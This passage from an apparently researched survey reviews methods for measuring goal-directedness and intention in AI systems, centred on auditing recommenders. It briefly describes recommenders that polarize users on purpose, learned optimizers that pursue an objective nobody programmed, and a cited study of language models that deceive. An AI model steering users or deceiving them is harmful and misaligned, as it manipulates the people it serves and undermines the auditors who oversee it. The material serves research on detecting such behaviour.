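The score for the true reward mostly fell as the goal region grew. A larger goal is easier to reach, so more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of optimization. Scores stayed high when the utility function was unknown and had to be found by search. The optimal policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the true reward did. An auditor using this search can therefore get a narrower goal than the one that produced the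 behaviour. In the first row, the search scored below the true reward, probably because it got stuck on a worse utility function.

The score dropped surprisingly far, from 37.8 to 2.4, when only a tenth of the moves were random. MEG's model policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but these random moves were as common beside the cliff as anywhere else. This difference probably explains much of the drop. A recommender that shows some items at random to collect data might therefore score low even if it pursued clicks consistently the rest of the time.

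### A recommender choosing between two items

An invented example shows how the measure could apply to steering. A recommender repeatedly chooses between two items, one of which is more likely to get a click. In half the cases, that item would also do more to make the user predictable, and the recommender picks it 90 percent of the time. In the other half, the other item would do more to make the user predictable, and the recommender picks the one more likely to get a click 60 percent of the time.

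An item has a utility of 1 if it is the better one for the goal in question and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often the best-fitting policy for each goal would pick the item that is better for clicks.

| Candidate goal | Same item best for both | Different items | MEG per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 75% | 75% | 0.13 |
| Predictability | 65% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Clicks + 0.69 × predictability | 90% | 60% | 0.19 |
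| What the recommender did | 90% | 60% | |

If clicks were the only goal, the policy would ignore which item made the user more predictable. The best-fitting policy for that goal therefore picks the click item at its average rate of 75 percent, whether clicks and predictability favour the same item or different ones. Under the combined goal, the click item leads by 1.69 when they favour the same item and by only 0.31 when they conflict. With β = 1.30, the policy picks the click item 90 percent of the time in the first case and 60 percent in the second.

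The extra 0.06 nats per choice is evidence that something besides clicks, as the example defines them, influences the recommender. Over 100 choices, the combined goal would typically make the record about 560 times as probable as clicks alone would, so luck soon becomes a poor explanation. The perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the combined goal has two adjustable numbers, β and the weight of 0.69, and only two percentages to match. Some other weight would have given a perfect fit to almost any other pair of percentages.

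The second influence could also be something other than predictability. The example treats every click advantage as equal, but one item may be slightly more likely than another to get a click, or far more likely. If the advantage were about 5.4 times as large in the cases where the considerations agree, clicks alone would produce the same 90 and 60 percent. The recommender might also favour popular items, which happen to make users predictable, or follow a rule that its designers added for another reason.

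Testing the recommender on new kinds of cases could distinguish between some of these explanations. When two items are equally likely to get a click, a recommender with the combined goal would pick the one that makes the user predictable 71 percent of the time, while one that optimizes only for clicks would pick each half the time. A result near 71 percent would rule out differences in click advantage as the explanation, but not a preference for popular items. It also would not prove that training favoured these choices because of their effect on users, which counterfactual retraining tests.

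### Access, cost and the choice of variables

An auditor can take the system's choices from logs, but computing MEG also requires knowing what other choices would have led to. The auditor must therefore be able to run different policies in the system's environment. On a live platform, this would mean showing people feeds chosen by the auditor or relying on a simulator of users.

When decisions affect later ones, the calculation works backwards from the last decision, then adjusts β and repeats. It raises β if the real system earns more utility than the model policy and lowers β if the system earns less. This is quick on a grid of 40 squares, but MacDermott and colleagues expect that it may be intractable for large systems, and they didn't test it on one.

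The result depends heavily on which variables the auditor measures. If the target is the system's own output, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, because some utility function rewards whatever the policy does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. A feed that pursued an outcome nobody measured could score close to zero, so a low score is not evidence that the system has no goal.

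MEG also measures behaviour only in the situations the system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. A utility function that predicts behaviour well today may fail after a change in the user base or the available posts.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. In its example, a medical system has learned exactly how each of two treatments affects patients, and its goal is known. Another drug then fixes every patient's blood pressure at one value. Two causal models fit everything an observer has seen. In one, the first treatment now succeeds 20 percent of the time and the second 80 percent. In the other, the rates are 80 and 40 percent. The observer can't tell which model the system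 has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

The problem is less severe when the new condition was already common in the data, so an auditor could be more confident about how a feed will treat a familiar type of user than about what it will do after a major redesign. Bellot and colleagues give a formula for when an observer can rule out at least one choice.

### Missing cheese and competing mice

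Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections are variations on the mouse:

- There is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other.
- A stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so its behaviour is trivially the best it can do.
- A black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

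The no-influence result resolves the first two, because the score is zero whenever the system's choices can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede this for the stone, but they note that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. That is true, but it is a minor problem if a score of zero means there is no evidence either way. We can't learn whether a mouse likes cheese by watching it in an empty grid, so we would need to watch it in a grid that contains cheese.

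They think the result may not cover the black hole example, depending on how the modeller draws the diagram. MacDermott and colleagues' version requires that no arrows lead from the mouse's moves to its utility, and a modeller might draw some here. But the reasoning behind the result still applies, because if every move leads to the same outcome, every policy has the same expected utility and the score is zero.

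Their objection about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. In a grid where these goals always coincide, they all predict the same moves and get the same score. An auditor has the same difficulty telling whether a feed pursues clicks, time in the app or habit formation, which usually rise together. Cases where the possible goals conflict can help distinguish them, as in the two-item example, but there will always be finer distinctions that no available case tests.

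The no-influence result also doesn't help when several agents respond to one another. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that smell the same cheese and watch each other move. If they compete and one turns away, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other's best move depends on which. Influence diagrams built for a single agent can't represent this, and the computation needed to solve the equivalent game grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A similar problem arises with recommenders, because creators change what they post to suit the ranking. An auditor could treat the creators' present behaviour as a fixed part of the environment, but the score would then hold only until the creators adapted.

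Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such scores describe how well a modelling framework fits a system, and they would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with many agents. They don't object to using the scores as a practical tool if researchers state their assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies similarly that such a measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to the candidate objectives.

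### Comparing a policy with optimized and random ones

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid naming a goal at all. They imagine two ways of producing a policy. One is to pick a policy at random. The other is to pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. Their score for a policy is

G = probability of getting this policy by the second method / probability of getting it by the first

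Calculating these probabilities directly would be impractical, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies by both methods and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, Bayes' rule makes the score p / (1 − p), so a policy with p = 0.8 scores 4. Another version compares policies for sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states, with policies for dense ones. The idea is that a sparse reward is a simpler goal and requires more looking ahead.

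The first test used 10,000 random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies optimized for a reward did so less often and passed through states with more exits. These clues weren't enough to tell whether the reward was sparse or dense.

In a simulated taxi game, classifiers learned to separate the two, but tests of what they had learned were inconclusive. In one test, Xu and Rivera altered trained policies so that they moved in about half of the states where they would have stayed put. The classifiers rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals. They seem to have partly learned to recognize frequent movement, which often accompanies the pursuit of a reward but isn't the same thing.

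Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, others from only ten tokens or one. A classifier using the models' internal activations correctly ranked the copies by how few tokens they had learned from, even on a second set of problems. This is only loosely analogous to measuring goal-directedness, because a model trained on fewer tokens doesn't necessarily pursue any outcome.

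For a deployed recommender, the main drawback is that the score doesn't identify the goal, so a high score doesn't show whether the system is steering users or pursuing clicks.

### Allowing for ability

A system may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. MEG doesn't separate these. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

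GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allowed, even if it did badly in absolute terms. To estimate the result at full ability, the researchers test the parts of a task separately. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gives slightly different readings each time. The researchers first measure the model's errors when it only has to estimate a block's height. They then simulate which blocks it would choose with errors of that size. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres and full ability would give 18, a model whose towers averaged 16.5 would score 0.5, because 16.5 is halfway between the two.

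In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, and build the towers while some actions went wrong and Wikipedia passages appeared as distractions. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to 1.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead without doing so. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not eliminate the drop in performance on larger tasks.

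The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. But a commenter on the forum post *GDM paper* pointed out that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts, where performance on each part predicts overall performance. The method also covers only the goal in the prompt, and Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short, which would conflict with careful measuring.

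That limit may help an auditor, because a shortfall on the assigned goal can be a sign of a competing goal. The recommender in the two-item example picked the better item for clicks 75 percent of the time overall. Suppose its click model could identify that item 95 percent of the time when tested alone. Its score for clicks would then be (0.75 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5), or about 0.56, and something other than poor prediction would have to explain the shortfall from 1. In most pipelines, the obvious explanations are the weights and filters that engineers chose.

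### Language models on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They asked the model to find its way to a goal square on grids of different sizes and compared its moves with the best possible ones. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

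Arghal and colleagues also tested whether a useless object would distract the model. On some grids the model needed a key to open a door, and it reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key, though some would have done so by chance. In a better-controlled test, the grid had two equally short routes with a key on one of them, and the model collected the key in 67 percent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress, in which case the second influence on its choices was that association rather than a plan.

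A system's mistake can also be reasonable given its internal representation of the environment. Arghal and colleagues decoded a map of the grid from the model's activations and found that, on average, 58 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the map had been accurate. A score based only on behaviour would count all of these moves as evidence against goal-directedness.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used a method closely related to MEG to fit a value for each state to the same model's choices. When they forced the model to move before it had reasoned, the fitted values predicted 29 percent of its moves in new states, little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four directions. After the model had reasoned, the values predicted 45 percent. The method did substantially better on the moves of an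 optimal planner, so the low figures probably reflect the model's behaviour more than a weakness of the method.

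## What do experiments on a system reveal that observation cannot?

Experiments show how a system would behave if its actions had different effects, which no record of its past behaviour contains. In Bellot and colleagues' medical example, two causal models fitted everything the observer had seen, but a trial with the new drug would have shown which treatment the system chooses.

Experiments of this kind can test whether a system is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, which requires the system to adapt its policy if its actions were to have different effects. The definition separates incidental effects from directed ones. Suppose a feed makes its users angrier. The anger is incidental if the pipeline would have arrived at the same policy had the same posts calmed them. If the policy would have been different, the anger may be part of the reason for it.

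### Changes that a system can adapt to

Kenton and colleagues pair every ordinary variable with a mechanism variable. An ordinary variable, such as which post a feed shows or whether the user clicks, takes a value on each occasion. Its mechanism variable is the rule that produces this value from its causes. For the post, the rule is the feed's policy for choosing posts, and for the click, it is how the user's interests and the post determine whether the user clicks.

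An engineer can alter a single click or change how users respond to posts. Only the second kind of change can test for agency, and it must stay in place while the system retrains so that the policy can adapt to it. If the engineer alters a single click after the policy is already in place, the policy can't adapt to the change.

*Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues) gives the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn to keep it green. If someone replaces the grass with a variety that needs less water, and he knows it, he may water less. His watering habits therefore depend on how grass responds to water.

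### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their method with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

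0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Suppose a mouse on icy ground can go left or right to find cheese, and right gives it the better chance. If it chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. A mouse that has learned to get cheese will go right, but so will a mouse that always turns right. To distinguish them, the experimenter changes how slippery the ice is or where the cheese usually is so that left becomes the better choice, gives the mouse time to learn, and checks whether it still goes right.

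| Chance of reaching the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | Right |

In the last row the cheese has become much less predictable, but going right is still best, so both mice would behave as before. A failure to adapt is evidence against agency only if the change made some other policy better.

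The mouse adapts to changes in both the ice and the cheese, but the ice matters to it only as a means. DeepMind (2022) explains how to show this: if the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. Kenton and colleagues draw an arrow from one mechanism to another when the second responds to changes in the first. They call the arrow terminal if it meets two conditions:

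1. The response continues when the experimenter cuts the variable off from everything it affects. This holds for the cheese but not for the mouse's position.
2. The response stops when the experimenter cuts the decision off from everything it affects. A mouse whose choice made no difference would have no reason to adapt.

An experiment in a simulator could show whether a feed that changes people's interests does so only to get later clicks. The experimenter would make later clicks independent of interests and retrain the feed. If the retrained policy no longer depended on how posts change interests, the original feed had been changing them only as a means to later clicks.

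### From experiments to a labelled diagram

Kenton and colleagues provide one algorithm that discovers the arrows and another that labels the variables. The discovery algorithm tests for an arrow from A to B by fixing every other variable, varying A and checking whether the probabilities for B change. It repeats this for each setting of the other variables until it finds a change or has tried them all. It treats mechanism variables the same way, then checks which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.

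The labelling algorithm needs no further experiments. It labels A a utility and B a decision wherever a terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of A to the mechanism of B. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them. In the mouse example, the cheese is a utility, the direction is a decision and the position is neither. If there are no terminal arrows, the diagram contains no agents.

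Researchers usually draw causal influence diagrams from their own understanding of a system. With these algorithms they can, in principle, test a diagram before relying on it, which turned out to be necessary for two well-known diagrams.

### A recommender rewarded for predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues proposed to make recommenders safer by rewarding them for the clicks that a model predicts instead of the clicks that users make. Their diagram looks roughly like this:

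```
original interests ──→ user model ──→ post ──→ later interests
                           │           │
                           └───────────┴──→ predicted clicks
```

The post cannot affect predicted clicks by changing the user's later interests, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on those interests. Everitt and colleagues therefore considered the design safe.

Kenton and colleagues object that this depends on where the click predictions come from. In practice, companies usually fit the prediction model to data from past users. If people began to develop a taste for outrage after seeing it, the new data would reflect this, the refitted model would predict more clicks on outrage, and the recommender would show more of it. The policy would then depend on how posts change people:

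```
how posts change people ──→ how the model scores posts ──→ policy
```

The original diagram leaves out the mechanisms, so it can't show this chain. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can interpret the recommender as influencing people in a goal-directed way. They also conclude that analysing incentives from an ordinary diagram is reliable only when no mechanism, apart from the decision rules, depends on another.

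They acknowledge that Everitt and colleagues probably meant a different kind of prediction, like those in Farquhar and colleagues' work on delicate variables. Roman Leventov, commenting at length on Kenton and colleagues' forum post, draws the diagram differently but agrees that the source of the predictions matters. If a fixed formula turned a user's estimated preferences into predicted clicks, the predictions could stay the same even if people began reacting to posts differently.

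A recommender's policy can depend on how its posts change people even if it isn't steering them, so this dependence is weaker evidence of steering than it seems. Suppose that sport posts turn some news readers into sport fans. A myopic recommender that retrains on its logs will then have data from more fans and show more sport, which it would not have done if the posts had changed nobody. But training never gave a post credit for creating a fan. The recommender adapted to people it had helped to change, and a different experiment is needed to distinguish this from changing them on purpose.

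### An agent made of two parts

In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. Training makes the critic's estimates more accurate. According to Kenton and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned incentive analysis because of a reasonable-looking diagram in which the critic is the only agent. The critic's utility in that diagram is its accuracy, and the path from its decision to its utility doesn't pass through the state of the world or the reward. Under the analysis, the critic therefore has no incentive to influence either, although the whole system clearly acts to get reward.

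Suppose the critic estimates five clicks for a post that narrows a user's interests and three for a varied post, so the actor chooses the narrowing post. An experimenter then changes the users so that the narrowing post brings only one click. If the experimenter holds the critic's estimates fixed, the actor keeps choosing the narrowing post. If the critic can learn, it lowers its estimate for that post to one, and the actor switches to the varied post.

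The algorithms find two agents here, a critic whose utility is accuracy and an actor whose utility is the critic's estimate, so analysis designed for a single agent doesn't apply. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a coarser diagram, with one agent that maximizes reward, is also accurate. That diagram shows the incentive to influence the world.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proved that the coarser diagram is valid for the one-step case, meaning that the coarse and detailed models give matching results under every intervention that both can represent. The actor and the critic together then count as a single agent whose utility is the reward.

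X's ranking stage has a similar structure. Its transformer learns to predict users' actions accurately, and a formula then puts the posts with the highest scores first. Together they optimize for engagement one post at a time, but an auditor who examined only the transformer would find only the objective of predicting accurately.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that could narrow an auditor's search. Under certain conditions on how the modeller groups the parts, components whose mechanisms never respond to anything can't together form a non-trivial agent. (They exclude trivial agents because anything maximizes a utility that gives every outcome the same value.) So if neither a pipeline's components nor the processes that tune them can adapt, regrouping the components under those conditions won't reveal a non-trivial agent.

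Jørgensen and colleagues measured degrees of collective agency by simulating five countries whose 1,000 citizens vote on pollution. They changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether treating each country as one agent predicted the new pollution levels better than assuming no change. Prediction error fell by 95 percent under a voting system that charges people for their effect on others and by 89 percent when the median vote won, but rose by 9 percent when one random citizen decided. An auditor could run the same kind of test on a pipeline's components, though nobody appears to have done so.

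### The process that made the policy

By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its design process. In the discussion of their post, Tom Everitt similarly attributes the agency behind a spinal reflex to evolution, because evolution would have given people different reflexes under different conditions. He contrasts this inherited agency with that of "proper agents" such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

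A trained recommender with fixed parameters is more like a reflex. If an auditor changes how simulated users respond and a frozen copy of the model keeps the same policy, the result is uninformative, because the frozen copy could not learn. The experiment has to include retraining and run long enough for it to finish. Effects of A/B tests and other outer loops may take much longer to appear, and an experiment that ends after one round of retraining will miss them.

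A frozen policy can still be harmful. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender followed its three-stage plan after training ended, when it was no longer an agent by this definition.

The distinction is less clear for systems that can adapt without retraining. MacDermott and colleagues note that language models can learn some things from a prompt, and they suggest treating adaptation as a matter of degree, which could be measured by how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, how many kinds of change it can cope with and how many goals it can switch to. They call content recommenders "somewhat goal-directed", with no drive to preserve themselves. The stages of a pipeline might score differently. Its ranking model may adapt only when engineers retrain it, while a language-model agent that tunes the pipeline, as in Meta's *CORAL*, could respond to a change as soon as it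 appears in the agent's measurements.

### Five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions. Several of them fail in a live recommender.

| Assumption | Does it hold in production? |
|---|---|
| Every decision affects a utility of its own agent, and separate agents have separate utilities | Often not, since several components may serve the same measure, such as watch time |
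| After any change, every agent adopts the best possible policy | No, since training usually finds a good policy and not the best one |
| An agent always chooses the same one of several equally good policies | No, since chance differences between training runs can lead to different policies |
| Only decisions have terminal arrows leading into their mechanisms | Possibly, if the diagram treats every trained component as a decision |
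| The experimenter can make any variable follow any rule | No, since nobody can dictate how people respond to posts |

Kenton and colleagues discuss two ways the first assumption can fail. If a person and a robot assistant share one utility, the labelling algorithm treats them as a single agent. This may not matter much to an auditor who wants to know what a pipeline as a whole optimizes for. The second failure is worse. If an agent's decision affects its own utility only through another agent's response to its policy, the algorithm misses the first agent entirely. It might therefore miss a component that gained only by changing how another component behaved.

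Auditors can account for random variation by repeating training runs, as in counterfactual retraining. A more serious obstacle is that they can't control how people respond, so they must simulate those responses, which are the part of the system that matters most.

When the assumptions fail, the algorithms can still find real decisions if three weaker conditions hold. The diagram must include the relevant utility or a variable on the way to it, this variable must matter enough to shape the policy, and some available change must alter the best policy in a way the agent can respond to. But the algorithms may then also mislabel other things as decisions.

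The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint, the thermometer built from it and whether the thermometer reads correctly. If the diagram includes all three, the blueprint is labelled a decision and a correct reading the utility, but if the reading is left out, the thermometer itself is labelled the utility. Similarly, an auditor who measures users' interests but not their later clicks could conclude that a feed changes interests for its own sake.

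Ryan Carey, who helped develop the incentive framework, commented on Kenton and colleagues' post that there is still no full procedure for identifying agents, because someone must first decide what counts as a policy. Everitt replied that when a system chooses repeatedly and learns from the results, it is natural to define its policy as whatever carries over from one round to the next. This definition works fairly well for software, where an auditor can identify the stored parameters and settings, but it is harder to apply to an ant or to a recommender's users. Leventov adds that a mechanism exists only in the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it or observe it separately.

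The abstract of the later published version, Kenton's *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, makes a more modest claim than the original. It describes discovering the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

### A hundred million comparisons

Even in a simulator, the basic search is expensive. Take ten ordinary variables and their ten mechanisms, each with only two possible values. There are 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs to test, and for each pair the other 18 variables have 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible settings. The search may therefore need up to

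380 × 262,144 = 99,614,720

comparisons. It can stop testing a pair as soon as it finds a difference, but where there is no arrow it must go through every setting. Many comparisons can share the same data, but that still leaves more than ten million distinct experiments, each repeated often enough to estimate probabilities.

Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods exist for some kinds of diagram. In the discussion of their post, Zac Kenton suggests merging variables to improve efficiency, and expects that the merged diagram would still show whether there is any agent, though not how many. Everitt writes that using an algorithm to list all the agents in an environment is "not possible, at least not yet", and thinks the work is mainly valuable for making arguments about agents precise.

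An auditor who suspects one specific effect doesn't need the full search. To test whether a feed's policy depends on how posts change people, the auditor can train the feed several times with each of two kinds of simulated user and compare the policies. In counterfactual retraining, one kind of user has preferences that the posts can't change. Testing under only one set of conditions could still miss an effect that appears under others.

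### Intended effects and side effects

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) addresses the harder question of whether a system acts in order to bring about a particular effect. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also guaranteed the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intends to get the money, since he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. Destroying the car is a side effect, because he would still start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed regardless.

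People can also act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help others, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and would not give for any one of these reasons alone. Ward and colleagues therefore let the experimenter guarantee several outcomes together, but only if each is necessary, which excludes the charity newsletter that Alice also receives. They also exclude unnecessary circumstances. If a user falls asleep with a video app running, the recommender gets the watch time whatever it shows, so it did not intend that viewing.

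Written as a test of a policy π against an alternative π′, the main condition is

utility of π ≤ utility of π′, with the outcome fixed as π would have caused it

The rough calculation for Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender applies this to polarization. The recommender showed a strongly left-wing user eight right-wing posts, which raised the user's chance of clicking a left-wing post from 0.4 to 0.75, and then showed fifteen left-wing posts. The alternative is to show left-wing posts throughout.

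| Posts shown | Does the user become polarized? | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 right-wing, then 15 left-wing | Yes, because of the posts | 8 × 0.1 + 15 × 0.75 = 12.05 |
| 23 left-wing | No | 23 × 0.4 = 9.20 |
| 23 left-wing | Yes, guaranteed after the eighth post | 8 × 0.4 + 15 × 0.75 = 14.45 |

The right-wing posts are worthwhile only because they polarize the user. If polarization were guaranteed, the alternative would bring 14.45 clicks instead of 12.05, so by this definition the recommender intends to polarize the user. Suppose another recommender shows political posts because people click on half of them but only 30 percent of gardening posts. The political posts also polarize people, but this doesn't affect clicks. Guaranteeing polarization would not bring gardening posts more clicks, so polarization is a side effect for this recommender.

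The same test distinguishes the two explanations for the feed that creates sport fans. Suppose that news readers turned into fans at the same rate whatever the feed showed. A myopic recommender would train on the same kinds of users as before and should learn the same policy. A recommender that had been showing sport to create fans could stop and show people what they already like. Counterfactual retraining distinguishes these cases less clearly, because in its comparison world nobody turns into a fan. Even a myopic recommender would then train on different users and might learn a different policy.

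Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The same graphical condition applies to an instrumental control incentive, but an intention concerns the reasons for the policy an agent actually has.

The definition doesn't determine whether the means are acceptable. In the paper's recommender example, the system can get someone to watch either by matching their taste or by showing addictive content, and both policies work every time. Either way, the recommender intends the person to watch. An auditor concerned about addiction has to include it in the diagram as a separate variable.

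### Applications to trained systems

Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour alone, so that they can test real systems without knowing their utility functions. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. They prove that this behavioural definition agrees with the original one if the system always adapts optimally and if it departs from the alternative policy only for a strict gain.

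In published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin, one agent had been trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still headed for the end of the level, so the goal of getting the coin could not by itself explain its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it. On the original levels, both agents would run right and pick up the coin, so watching them there would not reveal the difference.

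Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, by changing its prompts. When told to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. In a test that was harder to interpret, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

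But the added sentence also named the explosive, which may have made GPT-4 recognize what it was translating or give more weight to avoiding harm. An experiment on a recommender could go wrong in the same way. If an auditor added partisan clicks to a user's history to represent polarization that had already happened, the clicks would also give the recommender new information about the user's tastes.

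Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, turned the test into multiple-choice questions. For example, a model might suggest a painkiller for a headache and then learn that the user has already taken one. It scores a point for helpful intentions if it switches to another helpful option, such as rest. The largest models from several companies came close to a perfect score, and the smallest did worst. Ward and colleagues link the low scores to weak reasoning, so the test probably measures the ability to follow a changed situation as much as it measures intention. On questions about unethical means to a goal, such as spreading rumours about a superior to get their job, several models scored about as well as random guessing.

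*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a different test for autonomous agents. It starts from a record of what an agent did, generates alternative scenarios, and averages an agency score and an intention score over them. If the agency score is too low or the intention score falls in a middle range, the method reports insufficient evidence. An auditor could benefit from this option, since Orseau and colleagues' method can give a confident verdict even when all of its models fit badly.

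Other work uses the definition without running experiments. For example, *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts it as part of an account of "functional agency". Few studies have applied the definition to trained systems, and none tested a live recommender.

Even a successful experiment may not show where a goal came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports experiments on language models that deceive, and defines agency more strictly, as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. When a prompt supplies an objective and the model deceives to achieve it, the prompt is enough to explain the deception. According to the paper, no known experiment has established agency from deceptive behaviour by this standard. An auditor of a recommender has a similar problem if the designers' weights and rewards could explain its behaviour.

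## Can a goal be found inside a trained model?

Researchers have found plans inside networks that play games, and auditors have uncovered objectives that other researchers deliberately trained into language models. Nobody appears to have looked inside a recommender and found a goal of steering users. Behaviour alone doesn't settle whether a model works towards an outcome or only follows rules that training selected because they tended to produce it. Looking inside the model could help answer that question.

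### Learned optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues think most image classifiers are like bottle caps in this respect. The definition concerns a system's internal structure, so it avoids the problem that every deterministic policy is optimal for some objective.

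Training is itself an optimizer, since it searches through possible parameters. If the model it selects also searches, the model is a learned optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. Training then uses one objective to select the model, and the model uses a second to select its outputs. No programmer wrote the second objective, and it may differ from the first. Suppose an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward, so the agent may have learned to seek either. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it might navigate skilfully to the furniture.

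Three findings together would be good evidence of a learned optimizer: the model represents outcomes or future actions, it compares alternatives, and its choice changes in the expected way when someone alters the representation. The first is weak evidence by itself because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for all three in a network that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by reinforcement learning and had no built-in model of how the game works.

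The researchers first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a concept from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the network had probably computed most of the answer itself.

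The decoded arrows formed routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate, as expected if the network was still searching.

They then built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' directions to the agent's activations to mark the short route as one the agent would never use and to point the agent towards the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these changes, and after changes of similar size in random directions.

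| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Random change | Route of a box | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
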